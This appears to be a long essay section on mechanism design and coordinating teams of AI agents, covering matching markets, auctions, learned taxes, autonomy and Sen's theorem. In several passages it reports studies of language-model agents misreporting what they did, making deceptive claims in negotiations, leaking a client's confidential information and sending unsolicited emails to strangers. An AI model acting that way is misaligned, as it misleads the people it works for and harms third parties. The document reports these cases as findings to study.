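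For the new design, Roth and Elliott Peranson wrote a program in which students apply to jobs. It repairs the conflicts that each new applicant or couple creates. No theorem guaranteed success, so they tested it on the real rankings from five earlier years, and it found a stable match every time. In these runs, only about one applicant in a thousand got a different job when the other side made the offers, although students had argued fiercely about which side should. The clearinghouse adopted the program in 1997, and other professions later copied it. Hand-tuned designs can therefore be reused, at least in markets with a similar structure.

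### Spectrum auctions and electricity

When the US government began auctioning radio licences in 1994, economists had a similar problem with complements, which are goods worth more together than apart. Suppose two neighbouring licences are worth 10 to a phone company together but only 2 each alone. If the company buys one for 4 and the price of the other then rises above 8, it may be left with a licence that cost twice what it is worth. The designers reduced this risk by auctioning all the licences at once and keeping bidding open on all of them until nobody wanted to raise any bid. Later designs allowed bids for whole packages, but even twelve licences can form 4,095 packages.

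Bidders also used the rules in ways the designers hadn't intended. In an auction that began in 1996, US West wanted a rival, McLeod, to stop bidding for licence number 378. It raised the price of Iowa licences that McLeod was winning, with bids of $313,378 and $62,378 that ended in the licence number so that McLeod would understand the reason. The regulator responded by limiting bidders to fixed increments, so they could no longer put messages in the last digits.

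California's electricity market failed because its parts didn't fit together. According to Roth, economists designed only some of them, and others remained under regulation. Wholesale prices could rise freely, but utilities had to sell to consumers at much lower fixed prices, which nearly bankrupted them. Either pricing rule might have worked in a different system.

### Teams of language models with a shared goal

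Developers refine teams of language-model agents in much the same way, even when every agent has the same goal. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined 1,642 records of such teams at work, from seven software frameworks. Six experts read a smaller set to identify the kinds of failure, and a language model then labelled the rest. The table shows the breakdown of failures.

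| Category | Share of failures | Most common examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps, not knowing when to stop, ignoring the task's requirements |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning, drifting off the task, not asking for clarification |
| Verification | 23.5% | Checking wrongly or incompletely, stopping too early |

Cemri and colleagues then tried to repair ChatDev, a team of agents that play roles in a software company. The original team completed 25.0 per cent of a set of programming tasks. Clearer role descriptions raised this to 34.4 per cent. Requiring a senior agent to confirm that all problems were fixed before the team could finish raised it to 40.6 per cent. These percentages match 8, 11 and 13 tasks out of 32, so the size of the gains is uncertain. Most tasks still failed, which suggests that fixing one fault at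 a time has limits. The models were much weaker than current ones, and the mix of failures may have changed since.

The categories can still help a designer decide where to look. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) matches them to three places to put a check: the instructions each agent receives, the handoffs between agents, and the test the finished work must pass. Designers may even be able to predict some failures from a team's structure. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents that criticised each other's forecasts abandoned a correct minority view, while agents working in sequence gave a confident forecast without checking whether the earlier evidence had any substance. These are only individual cases, but a designer who knew about them could test for the same faults before using a similar team.

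Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the process inside a company. A lead agent divides a question among other agents, which search the web in parallel. Early versions created 50 agents for simple questions and searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist. When the lead agent gave vague instructions about a shortage of computer chips, one agent investigated the car industry's 2021 crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. The developers watched the agents work step by step, then added rules to the prompts, such as using one agent for a simple fact and more than ten only for complex research.

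The developers began with about 20 test questions. This was enough at first, because a single change to a prompt could raise the success rate from, say, 30 to 80 per cent. But small changes to the lead agent could alter the other agents' behaviour unpredictably, so the developers had to retest all the agents together. The finished system scored 90.2 per cent higher than a single agent on Anthropic's own research test and used about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat.

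People continue to intervene after a team is in use. In AI Village, which the nonprofit Sage launched in April 2025, several agents, each with its own computer, share a group chat while the public watches. Their first goal was to choose a charity and raise money for it, and they raised about $2,000. In December 2025, their goal was to perform random acts of kindness, and some of them sent thank-you emails to strangers, including the programmer Rob Pike, who complained angrily in public. The organisers then told the agents not to send unsolicited emails. The agents' goal didn't include avoiding annoyance to recipients, so the instructions changed only after a person complained.

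### Agents that work for different people

When agents belong to different people, no single developer can read all their records or change all their prompts. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 2,500 runs in which each agent had private documents and instructions and acted for its own client. Some clients had the same goal, some had partly conflicting goals, and others were opponents, such as a buyer and a seller. The agents used recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6.

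Some of the 20 kinds of failure they found don't require a conflict of interest. When the task didn't say who had a missing document, agents often didn't contact the colleague who had it, and then reported that nobody had provided it. No agent in any run went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim.

Trusting other agents is riskier when interests conflict, because a false claim may be deliberate. In one case, a merchant's agent said a product would be back in stock in 18 days, while a warehouse record showed units available. The shopper's agent noticed the contradiction but still gave up on the purchase.

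Failure is also harder to define, because withholding information is right for a negotiator protecting a client's lowest acceptable price but wrong for a compliance officer hiding evidence. In one dispute over poor service, both sides filed the same $24,000 settlement, which passed all ten checks on the outcome. A developer who looked only at the outcome would have missed that the supplier's agent revealed confidential information about the cause of the fault and scored only 4 out of 10 for its conduct.

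Shekkizhar and colleagues therefore recommend judging each agent by its own client's instructions and the rules of the exchange. Changing those rules can make dishonesty useless without changing any agent. In a sealed-bid auction that gave the item to the highest authorised bid, deceptive agents lost to honest ones that bid their full value. Programs did much of the labelling in this study, and people checked the most important cases, so the study is better evidence of which failures occur than of how often they occur.

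### Searching for a mechanism by computer

Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proposed in 2002 that a computer should design a new mechanism for each situation. In automated mechanism design, a person lists the possible outcomes, the agents' possible types, how likely each type is, and G. The computer then searches for the rule that gives the highest expected G while leaving agents no reason to lie.

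Suppose an assistant requests a room for a meeting that is equally likely to be a presentation or a chat. The large room is worth 10 for a presentation and 5 for a chat, and the small room is worth 2 and 4. Using the large room reduces the value to another group by 6. If G is the total value, presentations should get the large room and chats the small one, for a total of 4 in either case (10 − 6 for a presentation, 4 for a chat). But assistants prefer the large room for both types of meeting, so without payments they would all claim to have a presentation. The best rule without randomness gives everyone the small room, for an average total of 3.

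A computer that also considers lotteries finds a better rule. An assistant that reports a chat gets the small room. One that reports a presentation gets the large room with probability 0.8 and otherwise no room. A chat is worth 4 if the assistant is honest and 0.8 × 5 = 4 if it lies, so it has no reason to lie. A presentation is worth 8 if the assistant is honest and 2 if it lies. The average total is (0.8 × 4 + 4)/2 = 3.6. Few people would think of a rule that sometimes leaves a presentation without a room.

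Conitzer and Sandholm proved that finding the best rule without lotteries is NP-complete, like finding a useful social law. With lotteries, the problem becomes a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly. But the table of possible reports still grows fast. Ten agents with five types each can send almost ten million combinations. Later researchers trained neural networks to represent the rule instead of listing every combination. In 2019, Paul Dütting and colleagues used this method to rediscover several of the best known auctions and find good auctions for cases that theorists hadn't solved, although honesty was only approximately the best strategy.

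An optimised rule can be as fragile as a hand-tuned one. Suppose the large room is worth 5.5 to a chat, not 5. Lying then yields 4.4 instead of 4, so every assistant reports a presentation, and the average total falls to 1.4. The simple rule that gives everyone the small room would still yield 3. The designer can prevent this by lowering the probability from 0.8 to 0.7. Assistants with chats then report honestly whether the large room is worth 5 or 5.5, and the average total is 3.4. But the optimisation won't include this margin unless someone specifies that the figures may be wrong.

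### A planner that learns which rewards to add

A designer who doesn't know the agents' types or how they will respond can let a program learn from their behaviour. In *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018), two programs learned to play a social dilemma while a third, the planner, observed their actions and then added rewards or penalties. The planner's goal was to maximise the sum of the original payoffs.

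The planner's difficulty is that its rewards don't change this sum directly. They change only what the players learn to do next. It therefore predicts each player's next learning step. If θᵢ is the number that sets how often player i cooperates, Δθᵢ is the predicted change in that number, and V is the sum of the original payoffs, the planner adjusts its rewards to increase

Δθ₁ × (effect of θ₁ on V) + Δθ₂ × (effect of θ₂ on V).

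In other words, it pushes the players' learning in the direction that raises the total.

Baumann and colleagues tested the prisoner's dilemma and two other games. In Chicken, each player wants to defect only if the other cooperates. In the Stag Hunt, each wants to cooperate if the other does, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, but a player who cooperates alone gets a low payoff. The table shows how likely both players were to cooperate after 4,000 rounds, and after another 4,000 with the planner switched off.

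| Game | No planner | With planner | After switching it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag Hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

A temporary planner is enough for the Stag Hunt because the players need help only to reach the good equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation collapses without the planner. The planner at first mostly rewarded cooperation, but once defection was rare, it learned to penalise defection instead, so it seldom had to intervene to maintain cooperation.

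A person could have solved these games more easily. A player in this prisoner's dilemma gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, so any bonus above 1 for cooperating is enough to make cooperating the better choice. A learning planner would be more useful in games too complicated for such a calculation, but its best results in these tests required exact knowledge of how the players' learning would respond. When the planner had to estimate this from play, mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell to 61.3 per cent, and the average added reward or penalty rose from 0.77 to 3.31 per round. Owners of competing agents would probably not reveal how their agents learn.

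### Learned taxes

The AI Economist, which Stephan Zheng and colleagues at Salesforce introduced in 2020, applied a similar idea to a small simulated economy. Agents with different skills gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses for money. A planner set the rate for each tax bracket, and the revenue went back to the agents in equal shares. The agents learned how to work under the current taxes, while the planner learned which taxes led to the best results.

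The planner's G was productivity multiplied by a measure of equality. Its taxes scored 16 per cent higher than those set by a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. Agents also learned to avoid tax by alternating between high and low incomes, which can work when higher brackets have lower rates. If the rate is 50 per cent on the first 10 coins and 20 per cent above that, an agent that earns 10 coins in each of two periods pays 10 in tax, while one that earns 20 and then nothing pays 7. Because the agents kept learning, the planner could account for this response, whereas a formula that assumes fixed behaviour could not.

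The gain did not fully carry over to people. When human participants played a simplified version of the game, the learned taxes achieved about the same balance of equality and productivity as Saez's formula. That is still a good result for taxes learned without any data on people, but a government relying on the simulation would have overestimated the taxes' benefit.

### Language models that propose rules

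Newer systems use language models to write the rules. In the *LLM Economist* (2025), Seth Karten and colleagues had one model, the planner, propose tax rates, observe the results and revise its proposal. Up to 100 other agents, with backgrounds based on US census data, decided how much to work. The planner's taxes gave higher total welfare than those from Saez's formula. The planner needed no separate training and could explain its proposals in ordinary language.

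*Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) uses a language model to search for written norms for agents trying to survive in a grid world. The model repeatedly altered and combined sets of rules, keeping those that scored best on a mixture of productivity, survival and lack of conflict. This worked better here than having a strong model write the rules in one attempt, even with knowledge of how the score worked. On a scale from 0 to 1, the evolved rules scored 0.556, the rules written in one attempt scored 0.332, and general advice to be helpful, harmless and honest scored 0.249.

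The evolved rules also almost eliminated communication, cutting social actions from 62.2 per cent of what agents did to 0.9 per cent. This is efficient if talking wastes time in the grid world, but conversation earned no points, so we can't tell from the score whether anything valuable was lost. A person can at least notice the change by reading the rules, which is harder when a rule is stored in a neural network.

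Methods that automatically decide how the agents in a team should work together can also produce a different team structure when trained again. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) tested such methods and ran each test three times for this reason. Someone who adopts the first design may not know whether another run would have given a safer one.

### What people still have to do

All of these methods require people to choose G. The AI Economist maximised equality multiplied by productivity, and it would have learned different taxes if it had maximised productivity alone. In 2022, Raphael Koster and colleagues at DeepMind tried to leave this choice to the people affected. Groups of four played an investment game for money, and a program learned how to divide the proceeds so that players would vote for its scheme. The resulting scheme reduced initial inequality, penalised players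 who contributed little, and won majority votes against several standard alternatives. But the researchers still chose majority vote as the standard and let only the players vote. Such a vote can harm people who are excluded from it, as customers would be if two sellers voted on prices and approved a cartel.

People also have to judge whether the simulation is close enough to the real system. Roth and Peranson had years of real rankings to test their program on, and the laboratory experiment used people who could earn money. A designer of a new market for AI agents has no such history. An easier test is to change the assumptions one at a time, as with the value of the large room above, and see whether the chosen rule still works. This reveals errors in the figures the designer thought to vary, but not a feature missing from the simulation, such as bidders' ability to send messages in the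 last digits of a bid.

The hardest part to automate is noticing behaviour that no metric covers. People testing Anthropic's research system saw that it tended to choose websites written to rank highly in search engines over better sources such as academic papers. The automated tests had missed this, and the developers then added guidance on source quality to the prompts. Similarly, people had to read the records of agent teams before Cemri and colleagues could name their 14 kinds of failure. A language model could then look for the same failures in more than a thousand other records. Automation can therefore greatly reduce the work of finding known faults again, and language models may increasingly suggest new ones. Somebody still has to decide whether an unfamiliar behaviour is a fault, and *The Ineliminable Anchor* points out that a person who can act on it has to hear about it.

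## How much autonomy coherence costs

In Pigou's network, an authority can produce the best traffic pattern by assigning every driver to a road or by charging a toll. The average journey takes 45 minutes either way, but drivers choose their own road only under the toll. Two equally coherent designs can therefore leave agents with different amounts of autonomy.

### Four kinds of control

Autonomy is an agent's control over its own choices. The word covers at least four kinds of control, and an agent can have some without the others:

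- **Actions:** which options the agent has, and whether it picks among them itself.
- **Goals:** who decides what the agent tries to achieve.
- **Disclosure:** how much of its private information the agent must reveal.
- **Participation:** whether the agent can stay out of the system, or leave it.

A bidder in a compulsory auction can bid whatever it likes but can't opt out, whereas a worker who must follow every order can still resign at any time.

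Most definitions of autonomy in the AI literature concern actions. Lee and colleagues call an agent autonomous if it remains the main decision-maker, even if a user gave it its goal. They suggest measuring autonomy by the number of actions a platform permits, or by how often the platform audits its agents. Sifakis looks at the range of goals an agent can pursue, so a car that can overtake and cross junctions has more autonomy than one that only keeps to its lane. This is closer to competence than to control over goals, because the passenger chooses the destination in both cars.

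Constraining a software agent can also reduce its owner's autonomy. If a marketplace requires every shopping assistant to be generous to sellers, the rule may not matter to the assistants, but their owners lose control over programs that act for them.

### What each method takes

The table compares the methods from earlier sections in their usual forms.

| Method | Actions | Goals | Disclosure | Participation |
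|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toll | All still available, some cost more | Unchanged | Use of the road | Optional if there is another road |
| Truthful auction | Any bid allowed, but the rule picks the outcome | Unchanged | The agent's full valuation | Usually optional |
| Contract | Restricted after signing | Unchanged | Proof of performance | Optional until signing |
| Designed utility | Unrestricted | Set by the designer | The agent's effect on G | Decided by the designer |
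| Prosocial training | Unrestricted | Partly replaced | Nothing extra, but agents must know others' payoffs | Decided by whoever trains the agent |
| Social law | Some forbidden | Unchanged | Little, if agents obey | Compulsory within the system |
| Sanctions | All possible, some penalised | Unchanged | Conduct, to monitors | Compulsory within the system |

Every method takes away at least one kind of control, but rarely all four. A designer can often choose which kind to leave intact. Owners who want to keep their data private may prefer a toll to an auction, while owners who care most about their agents' loyalty may accept sanctions but not retraining.

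How much autonomy a method leaves people can depend more on its details than on what it is called. A toll worth an hour of drivers' time would empty Pigou's narrow road, just as closing it would. Even the ideal toll of $10 restricts a poor driver more than a rich one. If the only marketplace in a trade requires a contract, traders have little choice but to sign it.

### Two price lists

In a few cases, a designer can calculate how much coherence each loss of autonomy brings. One such case is the buyer and seller from the discussion of the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, whose values are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The best results possible without outside money are as follows.

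| What the two traders must accept | Share of possible gains from trade |
|---|---|
| Each says yes or no to a price of 50 | 75% |
| Each reports its exact value, but may stay out | 84% |
| Each reports its exact value and must take part | 100% |

Full disclosure adds 9 percentage points, and compulsory participation adds another 16. The theorem implies that some traders in the last row expect to lose by taking part.

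Pigou's network gives a similar list for control over actions. If the authority directs some of the drivers along the wide road, the average journey time is the same as under a toll that moves the same number of drivers. Directing half of them therefore gives the best result, and directing a quarter gives three quarters of the possible improvement. But when a quarter are directed, they spend an hour on the road while the others spend 45 minutes, so the authority would have to rotate which drivers it directs or compensate them.

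In both examples, taking away a little autonomy gets most of the benefit, but that isn't true of every system. The proof that warehouse robots never collide requires every robot to obey the reservation rule, and a single robot that ignores it can cause a crash.

### Must coherence cost autonomy?

A short argument suggests that it must:

1. A coherent system rules out some joint behaviour, namely whatever scores badly on G.
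2. A designer can rule out behaviour reliably only by removing options or altering goals.
3. Removing an agent's options or altering its goals reduces its autonomy.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and the first is hard to deny. The other two run into trouble in ordinary cases.

Traffic is coherent only if all drivers keep to the same side of the road. Once most drivers keep left, the rest want to keep left too, so nobody has to remove an option or change anyone's goals. The language-model agents in the naming game settled on a shared name in the same way. The second premise therefore fails whenever the behaviour that serves G is also an equilibrium that agents can find. Drivers who gain by crossing the line to overtake still need a law to stop them, but most drivers give up nothing they wanted.

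Tolls are another exception, because they change what an option costs without removing it. A defender of the argument could cover tolls by adding "or changing the consequences of an option" to the second premise, but the third premise would then have to count every change in consequences as a loss of autonomy. Few people would accept this, since it would mean that a shop reduces its customers' autonomy whenever it raises its prices.

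Suppose two players in the prisoner's dilemma freely sign a contract to pay each other 2.5 for cooperating. Each now does better by cooperating than by defecting, so each has fewer attractive options than before. Yet each used its control over its own actions to make the contract, and earns 3 instead of 1. Whether the contract reduced their autonomy depends on when one measures it. It did at the moment of action, but over the whole period the players had an extra option, which was to bind themselves. The argument that the contract respected their autonomy requires that they had a real alternative to signing. It is weaker for a software agent that signs on behalf of an owner who never saw the terms.

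A routing program given the wonderful life utility has a goal designed to serve the whole system. It pursues that goal and can choose any road. Its designer chose the goal, but someone also chose the goal of a program built to be selfish. The designer didn't replace an earlier goal, so it is hard to say what the program has lost.

One objection is that people raised to love their servitude are not free, even though they do what they want. This is a strong objection for people because they can reflect on their goals and might have formed others. It has less force for a program that can't revise its goals under any design. It would apply more to an agent that already had its own goals before someone retrained it.

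The argument is wrong as a general claim, but part of it is right. If agents would gain by acting against G, and the designer wants a guarantee that they won't, something about their options, payoffs or goals has to change. How much has to change depends on how far the agents' behaviour would otherwise be from what G requires.

### Sen's impossibility of a Paretian liberal

In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proved that even a very small amount of individual control can conflict with efficiency. His example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. There are three possible outcomes: Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does.

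Prude would prefer that nobody read the book, but would rather read it than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would like even more to make Prude read it.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prude** | Nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
| **Lewd** | Prude reads | Lewd reads | Nobody reads |

Suppose each person has the final say over whether to read the book when the other doesn't. Lewd prefers reading it to nobody reading it, so "Lewd reads" must rank above "nobody reads". Prude prefers that nobody read it, so "nobody reads" must rank above "Prude reads". But both prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so efficiency requires ranking "Prude reads" above "Lewd reads". The ranking is circular, so every outcome ranks below another.

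Sen's theorem shows that any rule for ranking outcomes that meets three conditions will, for some preferences, rank outcomes in a circle, such as A above B, B above C, and C above A. First, the rule must work for any preferences people may have. Second, if everyone prefers one outcome to another, the rule must rank the preferred outcome higher (the Pareto condition). Third, at least two people must each have the final say over at least one pair of outcomes.

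The book example covers the case where the two pairs share an outcome. For pairs with no outcome in common, suppose the first person decides between w and x, and the second between y and z. From best to worst, the first person ranks the outcomes z, w, x, y, and the second ranks them x, y, z, w. The first person's decision puts w above x, and both prefer x to y. The second person's decision puts y above z, and both prefer z to w, so the combined ranking is circular. If both people have the final say over the same pair, their decisions contradict each other whenever they disagree.

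Many designers choose a G that rises whenever every agent is better off, such as the agents' total utility. The theorem implies that a designer who always maximises such a G can't also guarantee two agents the final say over even one choice each, unless something limits the agents' preferences.

### Replies to Sen

**Trade in rights.** Prude and Lewd could make a deal in which Prude reads the book and Lewd doesn't. Both prefer this to Lewd reading it, which is what happens if each exercises their own right. Allan Gibbard showed in 1974 that rights that people can give up in such deals are compatible with the Pareto condition. The deal has the same weakness as the contract in the prisoner's dilemma. Prude would still rather not read the book, so someone has to check that Prude does, and a liberal may not want anyone to have that job.

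Saari and Petron (2019), in *Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem*, show that every example of Sen's problem has an associated game, and they credit Fine with recognising in 1975 that the book example is a prisoner's dilemma. They add that repeating the game can help here too, if players copy each other's last move.

**Limits on rights.** Saari and Petron also propose that people should lose the final say when their choice imposes a "strong negative externality". Choosing X over Y imposes one if someone else prefers Y to X and ranks at least one other outcome between them. Lewd's choice to read qualifies, because Prude ranks "Prude reads" between "nobody reads" and "Lewd reads". Prude's refusal qualifies too, because Lewd ranks "Lewd reads" between "Prude reads" and "nobody reads".

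Saari and Petron proved that in every preference cycle, each person suffers at least one strong externality. They also proved that the cycles disappear if people may decide only when their choice doesn't impose a strong externality on anyone. In their view, Sen's examples therefore describe societies in which everyone's choices badly affect someone else, rather than ordinary personal freedom.

Sen had already answered a more extreme version of this reply. His critics Claude Hillinger and Victoria Lapham wanted liberalism to protect only choices that don't affect others' welfare. In his answer, also titled *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1971), Sen called this an "empty box" because it defends a person's freedom only as long as nobody objects. Saari and Petron's rule does protect choices against mild objections, but it lets anyone with strong enough feelings override another person's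 choice, and an agent that knew the rule could fake those feelings.

**Limits on preferences.** Julian Blau showed in 1975 that the problem arises only if people have "nosy" preferences about someone else's affairs. Sen suggested that liberty may depend less on rules than on people learning to respect each other's personal choices. For software, this would mean changing the agents' preferences. But even a purely selfish agent can have nosy preferences. A program on a shared connection, for example, has a preference about whether another program slows down, because that affects its own delay.

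Others have tried to avoid the conflict by describing rights differently. According to the science website Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung proved that the conflict can still arise when people understand the same events in different ways.

The theorem still holds, but the replies narrow its consequences. No rule can guarantee both efficiency and individual control for all possible preferences, but the two need not conflict in a particular system. If agents care only about their own meeting rooms, the conflict may never arise.

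### Central control and Hayek's objection

If autonomy can get in the way of G, one might give it up and let a central planner decide. In principle, a planner that knows everything and whose orders agents always obey can't do worse than free agents, because it could order them to do what they would have done anyway. It can also do better, for example by moving all ten users to the cheap line at once, or by stopping two programs from switching links at the same moment.

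Central direction also makes a system easier for people to supervise. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) describes the usual design for language-model teams, in which a planner divides a request into steps and the other agents act only when the planner assigns them a step. A person can read and correct the plan before the other agents carry it out.

In his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek attacked the assumption that the planner knows everything. He argued that much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, such as which machine is idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. In his view, only the people on the spot have this knowledge, and no statistical summary can pass it on to a planner in time.

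In Hayek's best-known example, a new use for tin appears or a tin mine closes. The price rises, and people all over the world use less tin. They need to know only the price, and hardly any of them know why it rose.

The auction of computing slots is a small example of the advantage. Three agents value a slot at 10, 7 and 4, and there are two slots. A planner that doesn't know these values and assigns slots at random gets an average total of 14. If it instead sets a price of 5, the first two agents buy, and the total is 17, the highest possible. The planner never learns what a slot is worth to each agent, though it may have to try several prices before it finds one at which exactly two agents buy.

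Hayek's argument is strongest where knowledge is local and changes quickly, and where everything important has a price. It is weaker on Pigou's narrow road, where the price of driving doesn't include the delay to others. Computers have also made it much easier to send local knowledge to a centre than it was in 1945. But even with faster communication, booking assistants can still all call their meetings urgent.

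*Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026) notes that decentralised language-model agents can work in parallel on separate devices, each using its own local information, which saves time and can make the system more robust.

### Measured comparisons

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared central teams, in which an orchestrator divided up the work and checked the results, with decentralised teams, in which the agents debated until they agreed. The researchers gave every arrangement the same tools, prompts and total computing budget, and tested up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. The table shows average success rates for five of the six.

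| Task | Single agent | Central team | Decentralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 61% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | 66% |
| Repairing software | 52% | 51% | 49% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 33% |

The type of task mattered far more than whether a team was centralised or decentralised. Both kinds of team did well at financial analysis, where agents could study different documents at the same time, but badly at planning in Minecraft, where each step depends on the last and messages between agents used up the budget. Overall, Kim and colleagues report success rates of 46.3 per cent for centralised teams, 47.7 per cent for decentralised ones and 46.6 per cent for a single agent. Some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance, especially in software repair, where each model attempted only 20 problems.

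The results only partly supported the usual arguments for central and decentralised teams. Central teams contradicted themselves less and overlooked less information, as expected when an orchestrator checks the work, but they didn't have a higher overall success rate. They also didn't communicate less, needing 3.8 times as many turns as a single agent, compared with 3.6 times for decentralised teams. In a smaller test on web research, central teams with strong workers and a weak orchestrator did better than those with weak workers and a strong orchestrator, which suggests that ability was more useful in the workers.

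*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) reports a larger advantage for a mixture of the two. In one arrangement, a coordinator gave every agent a role. In another, agents worked in a fixed order, read the finished work of earlier agents, and chose their own role or dropped out. In a third, all agents chose their roles at the same time, knowing only which roles agents had taken in earlier tasks. A language model graded the results from 0.25 to 1.

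With eight GPT-4.1-mini agents, the fixed order scored 0.72, the coordinator 0.64 and simultaneous choice 0.50. With 16 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents, the fixed order scored 0.88 and the coordinator 0.77. Dochkina concludes that neither maximum control nor maximum autonomy works best.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of autonomy, though. Agents in the fixed order could read finished work, while the coordinator's agents worked in parallel and couldn't. The fixed-order agents' advantage may therefore come from better information rather than the freedom to choose roles. A fairer comparison would have the coordinator assign roles to agents working one after another. In a separate test with eight agents, the effect of letting agents choose their roles depended on the model. It slightly helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.59 compared with 0.57 for fixed roles) but hurt GLM-5, a model from the Chinese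 company Zhipu (0.52 compared with 0.57).

Neither study is strong evidence about agents with different owners. The agents on each team shared a task and had nothing to gain from its failure. An orchestrator could believe its workers' reports, and no worker had an owner who might object to the orders it received. In an open system, agents may misreport what they know or refuse to take part, and whoever owns the orchestrator can favour its own agents, as the dishonest operator did in the rebuilt Emergence World town. Kim and colleagues say that settings with several users still need testing. A useful experiment would give each agent a private payoff and private information, then vary whether there is a coordinator and who owns it.

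### Who chooses G?

A company that owns all the agents can choose G, but when the agents answer to different people, those people may disagree about what the system is for. One owner of a booking assistant may want rooms to go to the most urgent meetings, while another wants everyone to get an equal share. Adding up their utilities doesn't resolve the disagreement, because someone still has to decide how to scale each person's utility relative to the others'.

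Törnberg proposes that people should keep authority over a system's purposes and acceptable risks, while agents decide how to pursue those purposes. Of the four kinds of control, agents would keep most of their control over actions but not over the collective goal. Törnberg adds that the people in authority must answer to those affected. This principle is reasonable, but it gives no way to decide between affected people who want different things.

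One partial answer is to limit which goals a rule-maker may impose. King developed a formal method for systems with several levels of rules, in which higher-level rules constrain those who write the lower ones, as a human rights charter constrains a parliament. A program checks whether a lower-level rule could lead to a violation of a higher one, and finds small changes that would prevent the violation while staying close to what the rule's designer intended. King had in mind a network of environmental sensors with many owners. The network's operator might want as much data as possible, but a higher-level rule could protect the privacy of people near the sensors.

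Such limits protect owners from the worst choices of G without requiring them to agree on the best one. They also shift the dispute to whoever writes the highest rules. Sen's theorem applies there as well, so those writers may have to state in advance whether individual rights or unanimous preferences take priority when they conflict.

Owners are also protected when they can easily take their agents elsewhere, because an operator whose G neglects some owners will lose them. This protection is weak when one marketplace dominates, and it doesn't extend to people who have no agent in the system, such as the customers of a price cartel. They can influence G only if someone gives them a say in choosing it.
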